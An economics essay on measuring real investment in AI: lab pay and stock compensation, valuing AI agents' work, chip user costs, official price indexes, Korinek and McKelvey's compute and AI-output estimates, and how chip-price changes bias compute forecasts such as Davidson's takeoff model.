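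Some AI skills may stay scarce for longer than petroleum engineering skills did. Universities can teach the mathematics of machine learning, but few people can get experience training the largest models because few organizations have enough chips.

### What AI companies pay

The most famous offers are a poor guide to ordinary pay. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left in September 2026 after one year. Spread over five years, a $1 billion package would cost $200 million a year, about as much as 156 average Anthropic employees. But most of a large package usually consists of shares that the recruit receives only by staying, so the employer can end up paying far less than the advertised total.

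A few very highly paid hires can distort average pay. Suppose a company employs 1,000 people at $500,000 each and replaces ten of them with people paid $50 million each. Average pay nearly doubles, to $995,000, although 99 percent of the staff have had no rise. The median, the pay of the person in the middle, would stay at $500,000, but AI companies seldom publish it.

Even so, high pay at the leading laboratories extends well beyond a few star employees. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees average $1.5 million each in stock pay, according to figures the company showed investors (The Decoder, *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*). That is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid in stock before they went public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. Stock pay equalled 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about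 6 percent at 18 technology companies.

Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, reports that $1.1 billion of this was stock. At an annual rate, the average employee cost about $830,000 in stock and $450,000 in wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. These averages cover all employees, including sales staff and lawyers, so researchers may well earn more.

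Pay for AI and machine-learning engineers at startups rose by more than 30 percent in twelve months, apparently during 2025, according to Walker in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. The figure comes from customers of Carta, a company that keeps share records for startups. Over a longer period, the average startup employee's package shrank, and people hired in 2025 received about half as many shares as those hired in 2022. A deflator based on pay at startups in general would therefore have missed the rise for AI engineers, or even fallen. Some of the 30 percent may also reflect companies hiring more experienced engineers, rather than a higher price for the same work.

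### Why stock pay is hard to use as a price

Accountants usually value a stock award on the day the company grants it and spread that value over the years in which the employee earns it. If a company grants shares worth $1 million and their price then rises tenfold, the employee ends up with shares worth $10 million, but the company's accounts still show a cost of $1 million.

This explains how Anthropic's employees could become so much richer than their yearly pay suggests. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, their holdings were worth about $232 billion, or $44 million per employee, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026). That is about 34 times the average yearly staff cost. The total is the number of shares behind employees' options and restricted stock multiplied by the $83 sale price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO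 Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). It doesn't subtract the set price employees have to pay to turn options into shares. It also combines several years of awards with the later rise in the share price, so dividing it by the number of employees doesn't give the price of a year's work.

The value of a share award on its grant date is closer than the yearly expense to what a company must offer to hire someone now. The yearly expense includes parts of awards that the company made when its shares were cheap, so it can lag behind the pay of new recruits. It can also jump for reasons that have little to do with wages, as Anthropic's accounts suggest.

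EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's staff costs in the first half of 2026 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier. The increase was $2.6 billion, of which $1.9 billion was additional stock. Anthropic's workforce grew from about 940 people to about 5,300 over the 21 months to the end of September 2026. If that growth was steady, the workforce multiplied by 2.7 each year and cost per employee rose by a factor of about 2.2. Anthropic attributed the increase in stock and cash pay to headcount growth, but at constant cost per employee, headcount growth would explain only about a third of the $2.6 billion.

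Cost per employee then seems to have fallen by about a quarter. The $1.7 billion for the third quarter was only 8 percent above the average for the first two quarters, while steady hiring would have increased the workforce by about 45 percent between the midpoints of the two periods. The market price of AI researchers is unlikely to have dropped that much in a few months. The timing of stock awards, or a burst of hiring early in the year, more plausibly explains the fall. Staff cost per employee is therefore too erratic to use as a deflator for a single quarter.

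Headcount growth is easier to interpret for one company than for the field. Anthropic added more people in those 21 months than OpenAI's entire staff of about 4,000. Some came from other AI companies, so hiring them did not increase the number of people working on AI. Many of the new staff were not researchers. Even among scientists and engineers in American industry, 70 to 80 percent work outside R&D, according to Freeman and Salzman.

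### Do the highest-paid researchers produce more?

A company can profit from paying a researcher a very large salary even if that researcher is only slightly better than the next candidate. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of about $18 billion a year. A researcher whose decisions saved 1 percent of that would be worth about $180 million a year. A company can therefore reasonably pay someone a hundred times the average without believing that they do a hundred times as much research.

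Pay is a poor guide to the amount of labour because it can rise with the computing budget. A researcher who cuts computing costs by a given percentage saves ten times as much money when the budget is ten times as large, so their pay might also grow tenfold with no change in ability. The additional chips are already counted as compute, so treating the higher pay as more labour would count the growth in computing twice.

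The opposing view is that bidding mostly moves the same people between firms. When one laboratory hires a researcher from another, the second loses roughly what the first gains, so higher offers only raise pay, as in Romer's case of a subsidy with a fixed number of scientists. A company may even be paying partly to harm a competitor, which adds nothing to the industry's research.

Researchers who move between firms may still achieve more if their new employer has more chips or better colleagues, and they bring knowledge of methods that it lacked. But this spread of knowledge should count as better technology, not as additional researchers.

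Revenue figures can't establish how much researchers contribute. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, while 杨 gives estimates of $3.2 million for Meta and $2.5 million for Google. Anthropic argues in its prospectus that the concentration of talent matters more than the number of people. Exceptional staff might explain the high revenue, but so might the billions spent on computing, or a surge in demand for products that a smaller group had already designed. Revenue per employee is also an average, so it is a poor guide to what one more researcher would add.

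The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly concerns differences between people and the other concerns changes over time. A star who earns ten times as much as a colleague may contribute ten times as much. But if the star earned only twice as much as the colleague a year ago, and neither person's ability has changed, most of the increase is a higher price. People seldom become five times more able in a year, so a measure of growth in real investment should count a sudden rise in an existing researcher's pay almost entirely as a price increase, even if the researcher deserves the money.

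Very high pay may eventually lead people to work less. Fore reports that at least 400 early Anthropic employees have holdings worth $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Some may retire or start their own companies. If Anthropic then pays the others more to stay, its payroll could rise while its research staff shrinks.

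### Counting the work of AI agents

All four measures are based on people or their pay, but AI agents now do some of the work that laboratories used to give to engineers. Suppose the invented laboratory uses agents to write and test code, and would need 300 more engineers to do the same work without them. The chips and electricity for the agents cost $12 million a year. A customer would pay $40 million for the same use at list prices.

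| Way of valuing the agents' work | Value | Engineers at $450,000 that this would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing | $12 million | 27 |
| List price | $40 million | 89 |
| Pay of the engineers needed to replace them | $135 million | 300 |

The last figure is probably too high as a measure of value, because much of the work would not have been worth doing at $450,000 a year per engineer, so the laboratory would never have hired all 300. The first figure is probably too low, because some of the agents' tasks would have been worth doing even at an engineer's pay.

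According to Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, Anthropic's prospectus values the company's internal use of Claude at what customers would pay. This value grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and in April it first exceeded monthly staff costs excluding stock. *KI vor Menschen?* (2026), a German news report, calls Anthropic's comparison of the two a calculation trick, because the company doesn't pay itself the retail price.

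A rough calculation supports that criticism. Use that grows 250-fold in eight months at a steady rate doubles about once a month, so use in September would have been about 30 times use in April. Staff costs excluding stock were between $85 million and $210 million a month in the first half of the year. The September value would then be roughly $3 billion to $7 billion a month, well above the $1.5 billion a month that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the first half. List prices therefore greatly overstate what the company gives up to run its agents, though they may be useful for tracking growth in use.

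Statisticians have long counted machines as capital when they take over human work. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and statisticians treat the electronic machines that replaced them as equipment, not as additional clerks. Similarly, the work of AI agents can enter the accounts through the chips and electricity that run them. If a better model then completes the same tasks with half the computing, the accounts show less capital in use and better technology.

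Counting AI agents as computing is the natural choice for measuring real investment, because a company that runs them is buying chips and electricity. Neely points out that a company can cut its use of agents in an afternoon but can't cut its wage bill that quickly. It can also move the same chips from running agents to training a model, so the agents belong with the rest of its computing.

Leaving agents out of labour can mislead a forecaster who relates technical progress to research effort. If 150 people with agents do the work of 450 without them, a count of people would make each researcher look three times as productive as before. The forecaster might conclude that new ideas had become easier to find, when more work was going into finding them.

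Counting agents as labour requires a unit, however, and the number of agents is a poor one because a laboratory can run 1,000 slow copies of a model or 100 fast ones on the same chips. The time a person would have needed for the same tasks is a better unit, but it is hard to estimate for tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. It is also uncertain how much weight to give the agents' work. The computing needed to do one engineer's work costs $40,000 a year, so strict weighting by pay would value that work at less than a tenth of a human engineer's. The formula for labour composition also can't be applied in the year the agents arrive, because growth from zero has no logarithm. A matched-model index has the same difficulty with a new chip, which has no earlier price to compare.

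Whichever method a forecaster chooses, each chip should count only once. If the laboratory has 1,000 chips and uses 100 of them for agents, the forecaster can count either 1,000 chips and 150 workers, or 900 chips and the equivalent of 450 workers. Counting 1,000 chips and 450 workers would include the agents twice.

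## What do existing measures of real AI investment show?

Chips and researchers have no common physical unit, so adding them together requires weights. Economists usually weight the growth of each input by its share of total cost, just as the labour-composition formula weights groups of workers by their share of the payroll:

ln (X<sub>2</sub> / X<sub>1</sub>) = k × ln (C<sub>2</sub> / C<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − k) × ln (L<sub>2</sub> / L<sub>1</sub>)

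X is the combined input, C is computing and L is labour. The weight k is computing's share of total cost, averaged over the two years.

Cost shares are sensible weights if a laboratory divides its money well, meaning that it shifts spending between computing and salaries until an extra dollar on either would help its research equally. This reasoning fails when the laboratory can't get as many chips as it wants at the going price. Each chip is then worth more to the laboratory than it costs, so the index gives computing too little weight.

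### What a chip costs for one year

Salaries pay for a year's work, but the price of a chip buys several years of computing. Economists therefore treat a stock of chips as supplying a yearly flow of *capital services*. The price of that flow is the *user cost*. A company that rents chips can simply use the rent. For a company that owns them, the user cost of one chip is:

u = p × (i + d − g)

Here p is the chip's price at the start of the year, i is the interest rate, d is the fraction of chips that wear out during the year, and g is the expected change in the price of that chip model. Chip prices usually fall, which makes g negative and raises the user cost, because the owner bears the loss in value.

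Suppose a chip costs $30,000, the interest rate is 10 percent, a tenth of chips fail each year, and owners expect the price to fall by 30 percent over the year as better chips arrive. The annual user cost is $15,000, made up of $3,000 for interest, $3,000 for failures and $9,000 for the fall in price. If the chip runs all year, that comes to $1.71 an hour before electricity and the building.

We can add chips to the hypothetical example of the laboratory whose payroll tripled. The price of a chip rises to $36,000 in the second year, and the three percentages stay the same.

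| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 4,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 times |
| User cost of one chip | $15,000 | $18,000 | 1.2 times |
| Cost of chip services | $60 million | $180 million | 3 times |
| Payroll | $40 million | $120 million | 3 times |
| Labour input (weighted by relative pay) | 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 times |

Computing accounts for 60 percent of the cost in both years, so the formula gives:

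0.6 × ln 2.5 + 0.4 × ln 1.78 = 0.78

The laboratory's combined input grew to about 2.18 times its first-year level (e<sup>0.78</sup>) while its spending tripled, so the deflator rose by 37 percent (3 divided by 2.18).

The formula has to use the price change that owners expected. Using the actual 20 percent rise in the chip's price for g in the first year would give a user cost of zero, because the gain in the chip's value would exactly cover interest and wear. The index would then count computing as free during a shortage. Using market rents avoids this problem where they exist.

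Capital services also differ from investment, which usually means new purchases. The laboratory spent $230 million on 6,400 chips, 400 to replace failed ones and 6,000 to expand its stock from 4,000 to 10,000. If it buys another 6,400 chips in the third year, its investment doesn't grow, but its stock grows by 54 percent, to 15,400. The computing available for research can therefore grow rapidly even when chip purchases slow down.

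### How the US accounts treat AI spending

The American national accounts have no line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), recommends combining several imperfect series. The capital expenditure that large technology companies report includes projects unrelated to AI and leaves out data centres that they lease. The Census Bureau tracks data-centre construction, but this leaves out equipment, which makes up most of a data centre's value. The national accounts' line for computers and peripheral equipment covers both AI servers and ordinary office computers. Some researchers extend the investment trend from before 2023 and attribute anything above it to AI, but this method becomes less reliable each year.

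BEA deflates computers mainly with producer price indexes for American-made machines and import price indexes for foreign ones. Packaged software has its own price index. Companies don't sell the software they write for themselves, so BEA deflates that software using production costs, which are largely programmers' pay. It deflates R&D similarly, with an adjustment for productivity growth in the wider economy.

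These cost-based deflators cover every industry that writes software or does research, so AI pay has little effect on them. If AI researchers received 3 percent of all research pay and their pay rose by half, the pay index would rise by only 1.5 percent. That increase would be right for national R&D but far too small for an AI laboratory. A cost-based deflator also misses any gain from coding agents that exceeds the productivity adjustment.

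Real investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 9.6 percent for software and 7.5 percent for R&D, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Associated Press, 2026). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) then raised the estimate of growth in the whole economy from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, partly because investment had been stronger than first thought.

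Real investment in computers and peripheral equipment grew even faster. According to BEA's *Real gross private domestic investment* series, it was 33.8 percent higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Year-over-year growth reached 71.7 percent in the fourth quarter and was 65.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The category's price index rose 5 percent over the year to that last quarter, so nominal spending grew by about 74 percent.

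Equipment and R&D both belong in GDP because both are investment, but adding their lines in the national accounts to measure the inputs to AI would count some inputs twice. When a laboratory trains a model on its own chips, BEA records the chips as equipment and values the resulting research at cost, which includes the use of those chips.

AI's contribution to GDP growth is also a poor guide to the inputs AI companies obtain. GDP measures domestic production, so BEA subtracts imports, and much of the equipment comes from abroad. A server made in Taiwan and installed in Virginia adds almost nothing to American GDP, even though it does as much computing as one made in Texas. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), a post on economist Menzie Chinn's blog Econbrowser, estimates that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted.

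### Did official prices rise in 2026?

Computer prices in the accounts barely moved for several years before the boom pushed them up. BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for computers and peripheral equipment, which is set to 100 for 2017, averaged 101.4 in 2022 and 103.7 in 2025. The index then rose by 3.3 percent in a single quarter, from 104.3 in the last quarter of 2025 to 107.8 in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*), compared with 2.7 percent for the price index for everything bought in the United States.

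Import prices rose faster. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported a 1.3 percent rise in import prices for capital goods, the largest monthly rise since its monthly series began in 1988, partly because of computers and semiconductors. These prices rose 1.5 percent in October, breaking that record, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Import and Export Prices Each Rise 1.1% in October* (2026).

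| Price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computers bought by US businesses | Q4 2025 to Q1 2026 | +3.3% |
| Imported computers and parts, national accounts | Q4 2025 to Q1 2026 | +5.2% |
| Imported computers and parts, BLS | June to October 2026 | +9.5% |
| Imported computers and semiconductors, BLS | June to October 2026 | +11.1% |
| Imported semiconductors and other electronics | January to October 2026 | +39% |
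| H100 rental, one-year contract | October 2025 to April 2026 | +41% |

The second row comes from BEA's *Imports of goods* series. The third and fourth come from BLS, including its *Import Price Index (End Use)*. The semiconductor figure comes from Econbrowser's *October Import Prices Up* (2026), which gives it as 33 percent in logarithms. Chinn notes that the semiconductor index is in principle quality adjusted and that the dollar was strengthening, which would normally make imports cheaper. Import prices exclude tariffs, so they don't reflect everything American buyers pay.

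Marketplace's *Import prices are up for AI components, construction materials, and more* (2026) reports that war had made fuel and freight more expensive, so AI did not cause all of the increase. But Ken Simonson, chief economist of a construction trade association, told Marketplace that data-centre builders accept price increases as long as the project stays on schedule, while expensive imports were slowing the construction of homes and ordinary factories. We would expect this if AI companies were outbidding other buyers for the same supplies.

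Consumer prices rose too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis studied the prices of video and information equipment, which fell by 6.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 but were up by 12.2 percent in July 2026. The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026) reports that the bank attributed the increase more to AI demand than to tariffs. If the July figure is a twelve-month change, prices were about 20 percent higher than if they had fallen by 6.5 percent over that year.

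Official indexes registered the boom, but the index for business computers rose much less than chip rents. That index includes laptops and printers, and it measures the price of new equipment. BEA records a chip as investment once, when a company buys it. If the chip's rent later rises by 41 percent, the investment deflator doesn't change, even though a laboratory that rents its chips pays the higher price.

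The index has a larger weakness for earlier years. It rose 1.6 percent in 2025, while Epoch AI's measure of the price per unit of AI chip performance was falling about 31 percent a year. If BEA tracks models whose prices stay steady after launch, it may miss most of the gain from new ones, as happened with microprocessors. Official real investment in computers grew just under 50 percent in 2025, averaged over the four quarters. Replacing the official price change with Epoch AI's would raise that growth rate to nearly 120 percent. This is an upper limit, because office computers improved much more slowly than AI chips.

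### Counting chips by their electricity

Korinek and McKelvey avoid equipment price indexes by starting from the electricity that data centres use. Epoch AI, whose data they rely on, calculates the power of a group of chips as follows:

power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × server overhead × building overhead

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network. If cooling and other building needs add 20 percent, each H100 requires about 1,530 watts, and a megawatt supports around 650 of them. Someone who knows a data centre's power and its mix of chips can therefore estimate how many chips it contains.

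Korinek and McKelvey use this relationship to convert projected electricity use in the United States into hours of work for each type of chip. They multiply those hours by each chip's speed to get capacity in H100-equivalents. To get spending, they multiply the same hours by each chip's hourly rent, even for chips that companies own, much as national accountants estimate the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their homes. This *imputed rent* is a market-based version of user cost.

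| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |
| Cost of one H100-equivalent for a year | $33,900 | $26,500 | $20,500 |

The last row is spending divided by capacity. Spending grew by about 144 percent a year and capacity by about 213 percent, so the cost of an H100-equivalent fell by 22 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025.

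Their estimated electricity bill doubled in 2025. Unless electricity prices changed a lot, power use also roughly doubled, so computing per unit of electricity must have risen by about 55 percent for capacity to triple, which shows how much the mix of chips matters.

The electricity figures come from projections that SemiAnalysis published in 2024, so the 2025 estimate partly rests on a forecast. If companies ran their chips less intensively than SemiAnalysis expected, or data centres opened late, capacity was lower than projected. Korinek and McKelvey checked their results against global chip sales and found spending growth of 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for geography. The global and American growth rates are fairly close for 2025, but in 2024 American spending grew by less than 150 percent.

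### What constant rents leave out

Korinek and McKelvey simplify by assuming that each chip model's rent never changes. They set it at the lowest contract rate available for that model, since companies buy much of their computing on long private contracts. With rents fixed, the 22 percent fall in cost comes entirely from a shift towards chips that offer more computing per dollar of rent. For example, if old chips cost $3 an hour per H100-equivalent and new ones cost $2, raising the new chips' share of capacity from 20 to 90 percent lowers the average from $2.80 to $2.10, a drop of 25 percent.

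The method therefore can't detect when buyers bid up prices. If the rent of every model had risen 35 percent during 2025, that year's spending would have been $296 billion instead of $219 billion. Capacity would still have been 10.7 million H100-equivalents, because it is calculated without rents. The cost of one H100-equivalent would have risen 4 percent, from $26,500 in 2024 to $27,700, instead of falling 23 percent as a result of better chips.

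A rise of that size is realistic, given the recent jump in H100 contract prices, but long contracts would reduce its effect. If customers had signed new contracts for 40 percent of their capacity and still paid the old rents on the rest, the average rent would have risen by 14 percent and the cost of an H100-equivalent would have fallen by 12 percent.

Rents fell during the two years that Korinek and McKelvey studied. H100 contract prices dropped by about a fifth a year from early 2023 to October 2025. If rents for other chip models fell similarly and customers paid current rents, the cost of an H100-equivalent fell by about 38 percent a year, and spending grew by about 95 percent a year instead of 144. Long contracts would have delayed part of this fall. The published 22 percent decline is therefore probably too small for 2024 and 2025, and too large for a year of rising rents such as 2026.

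This criticism doesn't affect the estimate that capacity grew by 213 percent a year. But applying the 22 percent fall in price to some other spending figure could overstate capacity growth. If actual spending multiplied by 3.27 in a year when rents rose by 35 percent, dividing it by a price that had supposedly fallen by 23 percent would suggest that capacity had multiplied by 4.2. Capacity would actually have multiplied by 3.1, so the estimate would be too high by the same 35 percent.

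### From chips to AI output

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate how much more AI output the chips produced. Companies rarely publish how they use their computing, so they assume that half goes to *inference* (running finished models for users) and half to research, including training new models.

The price index for inference uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models. It groups models into tiers by test performance and tracks the lowest price per million tokens in each tier. A new top tier enters the index only a month after it appears, so its arrival doesn't distort the result. The price of a token at a given level of performance fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer a benchmark question. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about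 16 times as much output per dollar, a price fall of 94 percent. Combined with the growth in spending, this gives 39 times as much inference output each year.

The measure of training output uses an earlier estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by roughly two-thirds each year. Capacity grew to 3.1 times its previous level, and better algorithms multiplied the output of each unit by about 2.8, so training output grew 8.8-fold. This is essentially growth in *effective compute*, which is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

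The published growth of total output, 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025, matches a simple average of the two results. For 2024, the growth factors of 39.0 and 8.8 average 23.9, or growth of 2,290 percent. A simple average values both kinds of output at the first year's prices, so it gives a lot of weight to inference, whose price fell most. With equal spending on each, a Fisher index gives the geometric mean, 18.5, or growth of about 1,750 percent. Growth is very large either way, but the choice of average changes the figure by more than 500 percentage points.

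The inference figure also depends on stable profit margins, because it divides spending on computing by the price customers pay for tokens. If a seller cuts its gross margin from 50 to 25 percent, its price falls by a third and its calculated output rises by 50 percent, even though its chips produce the same amount as before. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins on inference are positive and modest, which they consider consistent with stable margins, but they acknowledge that they have little information about margins.

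Token prices are also hard to compare because, as Soto and colleagues explain, a more capable model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens for each task. Korinek and McKelvey adjust for longer answers using benchmark questions, but the trend may differ for ordinary tasks.

### Why an output price can't measure inputs

A deflator for AI output does not measure how many chips and researchers a laboratory has. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on the same chips and staff in each of two years, but in the second year a new algorithm doubles what they produce and the price of that output halves. Dividing spending by that price suggests that real investment doubled, although the chips and staff stayed the same. With Korinek and McKelvey's inference deflator, an unchanged chip budget would appear to grow 16-fold in a year.

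An output deflator can also overstate real investment. If chip rents rose by 35 percent in a year while better algorithms kept token prices falling, the deflator would show a large increase in real investment, even though the same budget would rent a quarter fewer chips.

An output measure is useful for estimating what AI companies can produce, but forecasters have to avoid counting algorithms twice. If a forecast already has a separate term for better algorithms, it needs a measure of physical capacity, because quality-adjusted training output would count the gain from algorithms again. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) call algorithmic progress the largest of the three forces behind their result, ahead of new data centres and better chips, so the double counting would be serious.

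### Are benchmark gains worth money?

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an "AI GDP", treating the AI industry as a separate economy that trades with the human one. They add research computing to sales of AI services, which they assume bring in 1.5 times the cost of the computing they use, and subtract imports of electricity and labour. Nominal AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. Adjusted for quality, the 2025 figure is $31 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as the American economy produces in a year.

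Nobody would have paid $31 trillion for that output. Customers used far more AI in 2025 because it had become cheap, and many of the extra uses would not have been worth paying for at 2023 prices. An anonymous review, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, recommends treating growth of 2,000 percent or more as a sign of productive capacity, not as growth in GDP or welfare.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic usefulness is uncertain. A model can do well on a test and still fail at the work a business needs. People also use powerful models for simple tasks that a cheaper one could do, so they don't get the full saving recorded in the index. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that American GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final output, and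 they treat these figures as an upper bound.

They also give reasons why official statistics may miss real value. Many people use AI for free, and this use is left out of measures based on revenue but included in estimates based on computing. Earlier studies found that statisticians had undercounted the benefits of computers and the internet, but not by enough to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could be different because it may replace human labour instead of only making workers more productive.

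How much a price fall matters depends on what AI is replacing. If a person charges $200 to review a contract and an AI model can do it equally well for $2, the customer saves $198 by switching. If the model's price then falls by another 94 percent, to 12 cents, the quality-adjusted index records 16 times as much output per dollar, but the customer saves only another $1.88. The second price fall matters much more for work that wasn't worth doing even at $2, such as checking every old contract in a company's files.

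## How much do higher chip prices bias forecasts of computing power?

Forecasters often estimate future computing power by multiplying expected spending by FLOP per dollar. When chip prices rise, this estimate can be right, too high or too low, depending on which prices they use for spending and which for FLOP per dollar.

Davidson's takeoff model forecasts the computing behind the largest training run, the single biggest effort to train an AI model. It multiplies three quantities:

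effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms relative to 2020. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the compute, software and effective compute both double.

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth in effective compute = growth in software + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in dollars

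Adding growth rates is exact when they are continuously compounded, as Davidson's are. Davidson guesses that once the world recognizes AI's value, spending on the largest training run will initially grow at a continuous rate of 97 percent, which multiplies it by e<sup>0.97</sup>, or about 2.6, in a year. Davidson puts software growth at 31 percent and the recent growth of FLOP per dollar at about 25 percent. The total is 153 percent, or roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (1.53 divided by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10). Most of the growth in spending comes from giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. When that share can't rise further, the total growth rate drops to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

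### When does a price rise cancel out?

If a laboratory buys N chips at a price of p each, and each chip performs q FLOP, it spends p × N and gets q / p FLOP per dollar. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives q × N, which doesn't depend on the price. If the price rises by a factor of m, the same chips cost m times as much and FLOP per dollar falls by the same factor, so the product stays the same.

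The price cancels only if both numbers use the same prices. The table shows what happens when they don't.

| | FLOP per dollar at the new prices | FLOP per dollar at the old prices |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at the new prices | Correct | Too high by a factor of m |
| Spending at the old prices | Too low by a factor of m | Correct |

For example, if spending on chips triples in a year while the number of chips bought doubles, the price of a chip rises by half. If each new chip is also 26 percent faster, which is the yearly improvement when performance doubles every three years, the computing power bought grows by a factor of 2.52 (2 × 1.26). A forecaster who expects FLOP per dollar to rise by 26 percent, as it would at a constant chip price, gets 3.78 (3 × 1.26). This is too high by a factor of 1.5, the same factor by which the price rose. FLOP per dollar actually falls by 16 percent (1.26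 ÷ 1.5 = 0.84), and 3 × 0.84 gives the correct 2.52.

Readers can't always tell which prices a published trend uses. Epoch AI's series for performance per dollar mostly excludes price changes after launch, so anyone who combines it with spending at 2026 prices risks the error in the top right of the table. If every buyer paid 41 percent more for the same chips, as customers did on new one-year H100 contracts, the forecast would be 41 percent too high. The true error would be smaller because some buyers are on older contracts.

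A trend measured over several decades already includes some bidding up of chip prices, because demand for computing grew throughout that time. Demand biases the forecast only to the extent that it now raises prices faster than it did over that period. If growing demand used to add 2 percent a year to the price of a given chip and now adds 10 percent, m grows by about 8 percent a year.

### Mistaking a shortage for slow progress

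A forecaster who measures FLOP per dollar during a shortage can make a much larger error in the opposite direction. If chips improve by 26 percent a year for two years while a shortage raises their prices by 50 percent, FLOP per dollar rises by only 6 percent in total, or about 3 percent a year.

Extrapolating that rate for ten years gives an increase of a third in FLOP per dollar. But if prices stay at their new level and chips keep improving at 26 percent a year, FLOP per dollar rises tenfold, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 7.6. If the shortage ends and prices return to their old level, it is too low by a factor of 11. The error is many times larger than the 50 percent price rise that caused it because the forecaster treated a one-time rise as one that would recur every two years.

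The same mistake exaggerates progress if the two years cover the end of a shortage. FLOP per dollar would then rise by 54 percent a year, and after ten years the extrapolation would be 7.6 times too high. Similarly, a fall in Nvidia's gross margin from 75 to 50 percent would double FLOP per dollar, but only once, by halving the price of a chip with a given production cost.

It is therefore safer to forecast chips' performance separately from their price. The forecaster can then extrapolate performance and state an assumption about whether prices will rise, stay high or return to their old level.

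A forecast that assumes steady growth in performance per dollar can be well off in a single year, even if the price of a given chip doesn't change. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and the gain in 2025 was 91 percent. The table compares the growth in purchased computing performance with a forecast that applies the average 49 percent gain in performance per dollar to both years.

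| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Growth in performance per dollar | 1.23 times | 1.91 times |
| Growth in performance bought | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Forecast from the average trend | 4.6 times | 2.4 times |

The forecast is about a fifth too high in 2024 and a fifth too low in 2025. Over the two years combined it is only 6 percent too low, but this is a generous test because Epoch AI fitted the trend to the same data. The yearly errors mostly reflect the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, not a shortage. With errors this large, a price bias of 20 percent would be hard to notice in any forecast of this kind.

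### How Davidson leaves out rising prices

Davidson excludes higher prices because production rather than money would limit a rapid expansion. Someone who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips in 2022 couldn't have done so, because Nvidia's data-centre business sold only about $10 billion worth a year. The buyer would have had to settle for chips much less suited to AI. Being willing to pay more could speed up production, but only to some extent. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in a single quarter by mid-2026, so the limit Davidson described was on how much the industry could expand in a year or two.

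Davidson therefore bases growth in dollars on how quickly manufacturers could produce more chips, and growth in FLOP per dollar on hardware research. Both quantities use constant chip prices (the bottom right of the table of price combinations), so a rise in the market price doesn't bias their product.

Ignoring the effect of demand on chip prices makes the forecast of dollars spent too low, since buyers will pay more than forecast for the same chips. It also makes the forecast of FLOP per dollar too high, because each dollar will buy less. These errors are equally large and in opposite directions, so the forecast of total computing power can still be right. In a footnote, Davidson worries that both forecasts will be "predictably too low", but this is right only for dollars. Davidson suggests that it might be clearer to drop dollars and speak of the number of chips and FLOP per chip.

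This approach also assumes that the price of a chip stays the same as chips improve. Davidson calls this a "bold assumption" and thinks the price of a leading chip might settle at around $10,000 in the long run. But prices rose a lot as chips became larger and more powerful. Epoch AI's figures imply that between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, performance per chip grew at a continuous rate of 59 percent a year, while performance per dollar grew at only 40 percent.

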